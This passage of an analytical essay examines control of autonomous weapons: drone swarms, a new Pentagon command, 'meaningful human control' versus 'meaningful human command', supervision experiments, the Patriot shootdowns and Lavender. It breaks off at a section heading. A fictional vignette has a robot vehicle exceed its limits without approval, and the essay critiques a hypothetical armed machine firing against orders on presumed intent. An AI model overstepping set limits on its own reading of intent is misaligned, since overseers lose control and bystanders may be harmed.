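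China has publicised the clearest example of one person directing a swarm. In January 2026, state television showed a test by the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. According to a summary by Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) in *PLA Watch*, one soldier could control more than 200 drones while algorithms allocated tasks and switched drones between reconnaissance, diversion and strike. NDTV adds that the drones could fly in precise formations. CETC's system is smaller but looks closer to a product. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes launch vehicles that carry 48 drones each and a separate command vehicle that can reportedly manage 96.

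These are claims by a military and a manufacturer about their own equipment. They suggest that one person can probably launch and steer a large group of drones under test conditions. They are much weaker evidence of what one person could do in a battle with jamming and civilians. "Control" could also mean anything from approving each strike to pressing a start button.

Two older kinds of system help show that these features can occur separately. A Patriot air-defence battery links a radar and several missile launchers to one control van, where the crew can approve each shot or let the computer fire automatically at any target that meets its criteria. Only the US president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and the missiles fly to targets that people chose in advance.

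| System | Who decides on strikes | Harm one order can do | Latitude | Shared software | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed ground robot in Ukraine | Usually a remote operator with one to four positions | One weapon's ammunition | Narrow: a set sector or zone | Partial, since many firms make them | Regular combat use; the 28-robot assault is unconfirmed |
| Humanoid offered for combat | An operator, according to the maker | Depends on the weapon | Potentially wide | High, if one firm fills large orders | Support tasks only |
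| Chinese swarm of 200 drones | One soldier and a program, in unclear proportions | Many strikes at once | Fairly wide: drones change roles | Probably the whole swarm | Test shown on state television |
| Patriot battery | The crew of one van, or its computer | Dozens of interceptors | Narrow: aircraft and missiles that meet set criteria | High across batteries | Decades of combat use |
| US nuclear release | The president | Up to a whole arsenal | Almost none | Common procedures and communications | In service, with no wartime use since 1945 |

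Of the systems in the table, the nuclear system has the most centralised decision and the most destructive order, and its missiles have almost no discretion. A humanoid with a rifle could be the opposite in all three respects. So making machines less autonomous would leave some worries about central control unresolved, and small weapons would still raise some worries about machine judgement.

### One headquarters and many controllers

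On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) describes it as dedicated to building and providing autonomous and robotic systems for the whole US military. The military already has eleven combatant commands, top-level headquarters that each cover a region or a function. A twelfth for robots sounds like a national version of the distant command post with its hundreds of drones.

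So far, though, the command's approved mission is mostly to bring the armed forces and industry together to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly. A small Pentagon team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, and wants to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to The National Law Review, the team handles strategy, resources and acquisition, while most of the funding and execution appears to stay with the Army, Navy and Air Force. Each service will also set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

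The most direct evidence on who would use the weapons is an October letter from the project's leaders. MeriTalk quotes it as saying that combatant commanders "must be able to wield them in combat", with each theatre building its own mix of systems. A drone in the Pacific would then be controlled by the Pacific commander's forces, as their rifles are now, whichever headquarters had bought it. Putting forces under one headquarters in this sense changes who buys, trains and sets standards, but it does not put their decisions to fire under one controller.

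The command could still have a large effect on shared software. The project's leaders want competitions and combat results to determine which systems the Pentagon buys in bulk and which it drops. If a few products win, units under many commanders may run the same code. Letting each theatre choose its own mix would work against this, and it's too early to know which tendency will be stronger.

The plans may also change. The command's mission statement includes delivering "persistent combat power", which could grow into a role in operations. The legal basis is unsettled. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. According to The National Law Review, however, the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress, and only the special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. If a later version of the command could fire the weapons itself,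 it would become a centrally controlled system, and people would have reason to worry about how much armed power it concentrated.

### Thresholds

A human shape does not affect any of the four features. A humanoid that guards a door for a sergeant is a soldier-like unit, but fifty thousand humanoids that take their orders from one headquarters and their updates from one company are a centrally controlled system. A tracked gun with a local operator is more like a soldier than they are. Foundation's chief executive makes a better argument for his robots when he says that they could walk into a building and go straight to the target, where an army would otherwise drop a bomb. That argument is about reducing the harm from one order, and a small drone or a tracked robot might do the same job if it could get up the stairs.

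Each feature is a matter of degree, so a set of thresholds separates the two kinds of system. A machine is soldier-like if its commander can follow what it does and stop it, if one order can do no more damage than a soldier or a small team could, if the order fixes the place, time and type of target, and if a software fault would affect only a few machines. A machine that fails any one of these conditions is not soldier-like. The remedy depends on which condition it fails, because a weapon that is too destructive needs a different fix from one whose order is too vague.

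No agreed numbers exist for these thresholds, but some can be roughly estimated. Suppose an operator needs fifteen seconds to check each target. Checking one target from each of four turrets takes a minute, while checking one from each of 200 drones takes fifty minutes, by which time most of the targets will have moved. The limit for individual attention must lie between four and 200 units, and it will be lower when targets move fast or civilians are close by.

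A threshold for firepower has to count everything that one order releases. In the reported attack near Lyman, a robot with two anti-tank launchers carried about as much as a soldier could, but the eighteen robots armed that way had thirty-six launchers between them. Whether the attack resembled a platoon or a single large weapon would depend on how many operators were choosing the targets. A threshold for shared software has to count every machine that runs the same version, including those in other units.

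## What meaningful human control requires, and the case for command instead

A commander who can follow what a machine is doing and stop it has some control over it, but people disagree about how much control is enough. The best-known standard, meaningful human control, requires people to have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon to be responsible for its effects. Some military researchers now want to replace it with a standard based on command, because they think autonomous machines lose much of their value if somebody has to supervise everything they do.

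### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. The British government had told parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 defence ministry doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step" and said this could be entirely legal. Article 36 objected that a human sets some parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of "human control" might exclude nothing. It used the word "meaningful" to ask for more control than that.

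Article 36 listed three requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

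These requirements applied to each individual attack. Article 36 accepted that one attack might include several target objects, but thought that human control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out multiple attacks that each needed fresh consideration of the target and its surroundings. Other people soon repeated the phrase "meaningful human control" without this condition. The UN disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) paper *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* noted that the phrase could then mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over individual attacks. The difference is large for a command post with several hundred drones, where officers might control the system well but have little control over most individual attacks.

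### Informed decisions and tested weapons

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person who sits in a room and presses a button that fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. The person fires the weapon but knows nothing about the target or the consequences. At the other extreme, someone who swings a sword controls the weapon directly.

Most modern weapons fall between these cases. A fighter pilot may fire at an aircraft too far away to see, relying entirely on sensors and computers, and another computer then guides the missile. Horowitz and Scharre think the pilot is still in control, because she combines the sensor data with what she knows about the weapon and the situation, and judges whether the attack is lawful.

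They derive three components from cases like this:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have sufficient information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and operators have trained with it, so that they can control its use effectively.

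The second component is less demanding than some campaigners wanted. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a non-governmental group, demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked full awareness of their target areas since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown rock can't be called back. A standard that most ordinary weapons fail would be of little use in identifying what is new about autonomous ones. They argue that a trained operator can control even a missile she can't recall, because she knows how it behaves and where it works badly.

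Their method has a limitation. CNAS (2015), the think tank where both men worked, told UN delegates that the components helped explain how people control weapons that are not autonomous. It took no position on whether the UN should adopt the concept. The pilot chooses an aircraft and knows how her missile will behave after that, but someone who launches an autonomous weapon needs to know which target it will select.

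### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their account on the philosophy of moral responsibility. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help an injured stranger but be unable to do so. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which its users act, and adapt both conditions to it.

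Their first condition, **tracking**, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The condition also covers how the system would behave if the circumstances were different. For example, it would register children at the target if, and only if, they were there. If their presence gave the commander a reason to call off the attack, the system's behaviour would change accordingly.

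A system can give the right answer many times and still fail this test. In one of their examples, an image classifier appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon could also do well in trials by recognising something that only happened to appear with the targets in those trials.

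The second condition, **tracing**, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. A drunk driver who causes a crash may have been incapable of driving safely at that moment, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink before driving. A commander can likewise be responsible for what a weapon does hours after she launched it.

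The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose the programmers know exactly when a weapon fails but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Each group then meets only part of what tracing requires, so nobody has meaningful control.

On this account, meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who wants a military advantage and doesn't care about civilians might knowingly use a weapon that can't distinguish them from soldiers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think such a weapon is under meaningful human control, since it tracks her reasons, however bad, and the attack clearly traces back to her.

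### One munition, two searches

A loitering munition shows how much these conditions depend on the task. Suppose a commander who wants to destroy enemy supply trucks studies live video of an area, then launches a munition that will crash into the first object whose shape and heat match a military truck. The munition has no link she could use to recall it. In one case it searches 1 square kilometre for 10 minutes, and in the other 100 square kilometres for 6 hours.

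The second search covers 100 times the area for 36 times as long. If civilian vehicles that could match the profile appear at a steady rate, the expected number is that rate multiplied by the area and the time, so the second search exposes the weapon to up to 3,600 times as many. The table uses invented rates of one lookalike per 10 square kilometres per hour for trucks and one per 10,000 square kilometres per hour for a military radar.

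| Target type | 1 km² for 10 minutes | 100 km² for 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.017 lookalikes (about 1 in 60) | 60 lookalikes |
| Military radar | 0.000017 (about 1 in 60,000) | 0.06 (about 1 in 17) |

The munition can attack only once and can't watch all 100 square kilometres at the same time, so it would encounter fewer than sixty civilian trucks. But the commander doesn't know where it will be at any moment, so she has to consider all sixty.

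Her information also gets older the longer the munition searches. At 30 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers 5 kilometres in 10 minutes and 180 kilometres in 6 hours. For the short search, she needs to know roughly what is on the roads within 5 kilometres. By the end of the long search, it may be dark, and the truck that the munition hits could have come from another province.

The type of target can compensate for much of this. On these numbers, a six-hour search for radars would encounter far fewer lookalikes than a six-hour search for trucks, and only about three or four times as many as the ten-minute search for trucks. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes assessing meaningful human control by time, geography and discernment, which fits the example well. However, a distinctive target reduces misidentification without helping the commander know who is nearby, and by the fifth hour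 a bus may be parked beside a correctly identified radar.

By Horowitz and Scharre's standard, the commander probably has sufficient information for the short search, because she has just seen the area and can reasonably judge whether an attack on any truck in it would be lawful. For the long search, she would make a conscious decision without sufficient information, however well she had trained.

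Tracking gives a similar result for a different reason. The munition can't recognise children and would dive on a truck full of them in either case. In the short search, the commander would have seen children on the video and not launched, so the combination of commander and munition responds to her reasons, apart from a gap of up to ten minutes. In the long search, the munition would still attack if children arrived in the fourth hour. Narrowing the task therefore improves tracking without improving the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control on a road that keeps them out.

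Both searches may satisfy the tracing condition. If the commander understands the munition and knows that people will hold her responsible, its attack traces back to her, even if she was gambling. So in the long search, someone can be to blame for a mistake that nobody had enough control to prevent.

### The lane and the command post

The lieutenant's robot guards one lane for twenty minutes while she watches, so its task resembles the short search. She knows the lane and can switch the gun off. If she has trained with the robot, her use of it meets the tracing condition and most of what Horowitz and Scharre require.

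The lieutenant's control is weakest over targets. The robot fires at armed fighters, but a fighter can become someone it must not shoot in about a second, by dropping a rifle and raising both hands. If the robot can't recognise surrender, tracking depends on the lieutenant noticing and reaching the switch before the robot fires. She could therefore control where and when the robot fights but not whether it shoots a particular person.

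The command post's drones attack radars and launchers, which are easier to recognise, but its officers give one order for the whole region. Each radar has its own surroundings, and Article 36's limit on multiple attacks seems to fit this case closely. The program may track the officers' general reason for the attack, disabling the air defences, without tracking their reason to spare a clinic next to one of the launchers.

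Tracing is also harder here. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general must consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in the place where it will be used, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Someone at the command post must be able to judge all of this for several kinds of weapon and for the program that coordinates them.

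The officers could divide the task. They might approve strikes on ten radars in a valley they have just surveyed, with a damage estimate for each and a twenty-minute limit, and then move on to the next valley. This would look a lot like an ordinary planned air attack. Meaningful human control is lost when one decision covers more situations than anyone has examined, which a large number of drones doesn't cause by itself.

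Neither account limits how much harm a decision may do. A president who launches a well-tested nuclear missile at a carefully studied target might satisfy both, so meaningful human control can't address every worry people have about central control of very destructive weapons.

### Vagueness and distributed control

Critics often complain that the phrase "meaningful human control" is vague. Horowitz and Scharre themselves warned that, at best, it shifts the debate to what counts as "meaningful". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, point out that international agreement on human responsibility does not extend to that question. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, found that the term still had no universally accepted definition and was not part of international humanitarian law. UN negotiators have since moved to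 other wording.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores a state's control over a weapon it uses on five dimensions: the extent to which the state understands the weapon, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene, and can audit its decisions afterwards. For override, a weapon scores 0 if nobody can abort its attack, 0.5 if aborting needs a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort it. The total is a weighted sum, and its designers found no published basis for the weights. People who disagree about whether override or prediction matters more could therefore give the same weapon quite different scores.

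The vagueness of "meaningful human control" is less damaging than it appears, because the law of war already relies on similar terms. The rule of proportionality forbids "excessive" civilian harm without specifying how much is excessive, and armies apply it every day. But they can draw on decades of practice, manuals and legal argument, very little of which exists for meaningful human control.

A related objection is that the standard is redundant. According to the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, the law already requires attackers to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects, so repeating that requirement adds nothing. Some supporters of the standard would accept this because they see it as a guide to designing weapons that people can use lawfully. Others want a separate rule that would prohibit a weapon without meaningful human control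 even if its attacks were otherwise lawful. They have to explain what would be wrong with such a weapon, and they usually cite accountability or the moral weight of a decision to kill.

Merel Ekelhof (2018), a researcher who studied targeting through interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners, makes a more practical criticism in the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons*. The post describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Staff have already chosen and checked the target, estimated the damage to its surroundings and recommended the weapons. The pilot receives the coordinates and flies towards them. The bomb's computer suggests when to release it, the pilot presses a switch, and satellite signals guide the bomb down. The pilot typically never sees the compound and makes no legal assessment.

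This looks uncomfortably like pressing a button when a light comes on. Ekelhof thinks it's a mistake to ask whether the pilot has meaningful control, because control in a modern air force is spread over many people who plan, approve and carry out an attack. She would ask instead who should control which decisions, and whether the organisation as a whole keeps control of the critical ones. In a later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, she concludes that meaningful human control "is not the only, or the best, approach" to describing the human role.

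Few of the standard's main advocates expect one operator to do everything, which is the view her example seriously challenges. Writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Heather Roff, who helped develop the standard, says that even the earliest version did not require physical control of the weapon, and that human control includes the processes and doctrines around it. Horowitz and Scharre let each person answer for a part of the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant person to be a designer.

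The F-16 case also differs from the long munition search because, although the pilot didn't examine the compound, other people did and approved an attack on it. Nobody has examined the truck that the munition finds in its fourth hour. Distributing control among many people works only if at least one of them has considered the thing that gets hit, or has good grounds to expect that anything the weapon hits in the search area will be a lawful target.

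### Mission command and its extension to machines

Armies already have a way to delegate decisions that nobody can foresee in detail. Mission command, which leaves the method to subordinates, goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, where it was called *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. The commander's intent consists of the operation's purpose, general method and desired end state. Australian doctrine describes "disciplined initiative" as a duty, so a lieutenant who finds a bridge destroyed should look for another crossing that serves the same purpose. The system depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem.

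Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, was the first to propose a version for autonomous weapons. She worried about machines that act too fast for people to follow or so slowly that people stop paying attention, and about large groups of machines acting in parallel. She based her proposal on the advance care directive, in which patients decide what treatment they want before they lose the ability to choose. Commanders would first work through simulations, with fast systems slowed down and slow ones sped up, and then sign an "advance control directive" that states what the machines may do. Devitt leaves open what the directives would contain and whether the machines would be predictable enough.

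The 2026 proposal by Hepworth and colleagues uses the same name for a different idea. They want machines to be subordinates under mission command, acting by themselves within the commander's intent. They give three main reasons. Constant supervision conflicts with one purpose of autonomy, which is to act faster than the enemy. It also needs a communications link, which an enemy can jam or exploit. And armies already assign responsibility through command, so a standard built on command would fit the way they work. The U.S. Army also has a practical interest. Its *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams* describes a programme that aims to bring robots into the "intent, trust and understanding cycle" so that soldiers need not spend most of their attention operating them.

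Under the proposal, a machine that receives a mission could divide it up and delegate the parts to other machines, and robots would hold the equivalent of a rank. By contrast, the Stop Killer Robots campaign's *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to the UN expert group in March, says that chains of command must always be human and that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

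### The evacuation vignette

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional casualty evacuation rather than an attack. A soldier is unconscious and needs surgery, and enemy air defences make a helicopter too dangerous. The commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle, in ordinary speech, to take the casualty to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes: one fast and over open ground, one partly covered, and one well hidden but slow and steep.

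The commander chooses the second route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, and send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. It repeats the mission back and sets off. When it raises more dust than expected, it slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey time, and informs the commander.

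Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The only suitable detour adds 7%, so the vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, reasoning that the commander wants to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. The commander receives the message when the vehicle is partway along the detour and approves, and the soldier reaches surgery.

Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise ratings of whether machines can meet the principles of mission command. The ratings come from Bunker's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020). In the table, "partly" means Bunker answered both yes and no.

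| What mission command asks of a subordinate | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the commander and being trusted | No | No |
| Sharing an understanding of the problem | Partly | Yes, if the commander has confidence in how the machine functions |
| Acting on the commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Carrying out mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Showing disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, inside set limits |
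| Accepting risk | Yes | Yes |

According to the Association of the U.S. Army's (AUSA) summary of his paper, Bunker was more cautious partly because machines have no morals or emotions and don't understand honour, integrity or self-sacrifice. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a commander can have well-founded confidence in a machine that doesn't trust anyone back. This seems reasonable where trust is concerned, since people rely on bridges and parachutes in much the same way.

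The other upgrades have less support. Hepworth and colleagues draw on a literature review and recent advances in AI, but their main illustration is a fictional scenario in which they have the vehicle interpret its orders correctly. The scenario shows what success would look like, but it isn't evidence of how often a real machine would succeed.

The story also leaves out the hardest part of the problem. The vehicle exceeded its limit without approval, and this was probably right, because waiting beside the tree could have killed the patient. But when an armed machine loses its link, holding fire is usually safer for civilians. Suppose its orders forbid it to shoot within fifty metres of a house without permission, but it shoots because it concludes that its commander would surely make an exception. Approval a few minutes later can't undo any harm to the people in the house.

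### Intent without a subordinate who understands

With a human subordinate, a statement of intent covers cases the order left out. Suppose the lieutenant asks a corporal to hold the lane against armed fighters for twenty minutes so that the platoon can cross the village. If the platoon turns back after five minutes, the corporal can see that the lane no longer matters. If an old man comes down the lane holding a rifle by the barrel to hand it in, the corporal will probably not shoot.

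Hepworth and colleagues concede that researchers have not measured, formalised or even defined machines' understanding in this sense. They propose relying on a functional model, in which the machine represents the mission, its limits and the commander's aims well enough to act on them. This may be enough, because a commander can't observe a corporal's understanding directly either and judges it by what the corporal says and does.

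If so, testers have to judge the robot by its behaviour, and they can use tracking to decide what to look for. They could give the robot many situations in which the literal order and its purpose conflict, and check whether its actions change when the commander's reasons would. They could vary one fact at a time, such as how the old man holds the rifle. Asking the robot to repeat its orders is a much weaker test, because a program may restate an order fluently and still mistake the man for a fighter.

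Even a good test result would apply mainly to situations like those tested. The classifier that looked for snow would have passed any test that used similar photographs. Enemies will also search for situations the testers missed, for example by dressing a target in whatever the machine treats as civilian. Commanders face this problem with people too, but a commander and a corporal share a great deal of understanding that nobody has to specify, including a lifetime of experience with old men and a knowledge of what surrender looks like. Shared understanding matters in mission command largely because it makes soldiers' behaviour more dependable in situations they haven't rehearsed.

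Unlike a robot, a corporal can also answer for a bad decision. If responsibility stays with the commander, as Hepworth and colleagues intend, she answers for every choice the machine makes on her behalf. That gives her a reason to delegate less to it than to a corporal who performs equally well.

Control in the vignette came mostly from ordinary measures: an approved route, a 5% limit and instructions on when to report. In the lane, too, a robot with a fixed sector, a twenty-minute limit and an order to hold fire when in doubt has little need to interpret the lieutenant's purpose. The same is true of a munition that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes. Machines must rely much more on the commander's intent in a six-hour search, or when ordered to destroy a region's air defences before morning, because no list of limits will cover everything they meet. Meaningful human command is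 therefore easiest to defend for small, bounded tasks, where commanders could manage almost as well without it.

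## Whether human supervision works in practice

Most proposals for controlling autonomous weapons include a human supervisor who either must approve each attack or watches and can step in. This protects people only if the supervisor stops bad attacks. Psychologists have tested how well people do this with simulated targets, and a few real cases show how supervision can fail.

### What an approval adds

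Suppose a program proposes 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. An officer who rejects half the list at random leaves 45 right targets and 5 wrong ones. Fewer people die by mistake, but 10% of strikes still hit a wrong target. An officer who rejects 8 of the wrong targets and 9 of the right ones leaves 81 right and 2 wrong, so the error rate falls to about 2.4%.

More generally, let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong proposals that the officer rejects, and *f* the share of right proposals that the officer rejects. The share of approved strikes that are wrong is then

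e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

An officer's approval makes strikes more accurate only if the officer rejects wrong targets more readily than right ones. If the officer rejects both at the same rate, the share of strikes that hit wrong targets equals the share of wrong targets among those the machine proposed, however many the officer rejects. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes the officer reject fewer wrong targets. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, makes the officer reject more right ones.

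### Experiments with machine advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice, which they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

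People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. The participants were also poor at telling the aircraft apart. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, barely more than they would have got by guessing. Someone who can't do the task has little reason to reject advice, so their approval adds little.

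Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right; for rounds in which it was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be, while the civilians hardly did.

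By the study's count, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of these rounds, but this probably exaggerates their aversion. Judging by the number of rounds analysed, the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed was counted as rejecting correct advice. The cadets' advantage may come from their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but it could also arise because West Point selects its students or because the civilians took the test three years earlier.

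*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people often deferred to a robot whose advice was random. The 135 participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A humanoid robot, which had told them it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their initial answers were 72.1% accurate, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed.

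The difference probably has a lot to do with what people could check. Participants in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the picture with a guide, but in the robot experiment the evidence had disappeared. Those who changed their first answer in the robot experiment had been less sure of it than those who kept it. Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce real military targeting, but supervisors often face a similar problem when a program summarises data they can't examine.

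The most realistic experiment found no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting program, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the program, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the difference.

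This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a machine, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes, because an officer can be suspicious of every recommendation without being able to tell which ones are wrong. More detail could help officers spot bad recommendations, but it could also make those recommendations more persuasive. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at US war colleges and found that they trusted AI more when it was precise and under some human control. The survey measures what officers say about AI, which may differ from how they respond to its recommendations after reviewing dozens on a night shift.

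### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew of an American Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

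The crew could check the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which automatically answers a radio query. They got no answer because the Tornado's IFF had a fault that the two airmen aboard didn't know about. The crew fired, and both airmen died.

The lack of an IFF reply was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the Patriot's computer had already treated it as one sign of a hostile missile. The crew's check therefore partly repeated the computer's reasoning. A better check would have used information the computer didn't have. But the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

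Waiting might have saved the airmen, since the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The computer's criteria also covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US investigators found no negligence by the crew.

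The next day, another Patriot battery locked its radar on an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time a military investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two batteries, according to Ricks (2004), *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the operators responsible.

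CBS-11 News (2004) found that friendly aircraft had been appearing on Patriot screens as incoming missiles. The Army credited Patriots with shooting down all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles they engaged, so on those figures two of the eleven targets they shot down were friendly aircraft. Commanders later barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The ban ensures that a person decides whether to fire, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had made that decision themselves. Another crew with the same screen, training and minute to decide would probably have done the same.

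### Lavender and the Iran war

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a program the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify people as suspected militants. Their sources were six unnamed intelligence officers. The list of targets reportedly had 37,000 names. One user said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

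The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, that its systems helped human analysts without replacing them, and that the reported figures were "baseless in fact". The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, summarises both accounts and treats the review times, error rates and number of targets as disputed. Kahn and colleagues cite later reporting by the Washington Post and think the claim that reviews took seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the military's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required.

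Even if the claim was right, the length of the list does not explain such short reviews. Reviewing 37,000 names for five minutes each would take about 3,100 hours, which ten officers working ten hours a day could do in a month. If the military spent only 20 seconds on each name, its commanders chose speed over checking, and a less trusting officer at the screen could have done little about it.

Shereshevsky worries instead that AI could supply too many targets, even if every one were lawful. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often limited their attacks partly because they could find only so many targets. In his illustration, human analysts might identify a hundred targets in a year, while an AI system might produce fifty a day. An officer could check each one properly and still approve far more destruction than before. One remedy he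 discusses is to presume that a strike is illegal if a program helped select the target and civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

Kahn and colleagues cite press reports that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Maven combines data to help staff identify targets, and it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The reports concern speed and are not findings from an investigation. They don't establish that AI caused any particular mistaken strike or that human reviewers prevented one.

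Before the war, a US Army unit used Maven and about twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that, ideally, software that handles technical detail gives people more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack is lawful. But an army can also respond by employing fewer people or attacking more targets.

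### Two hundred requests and one operator

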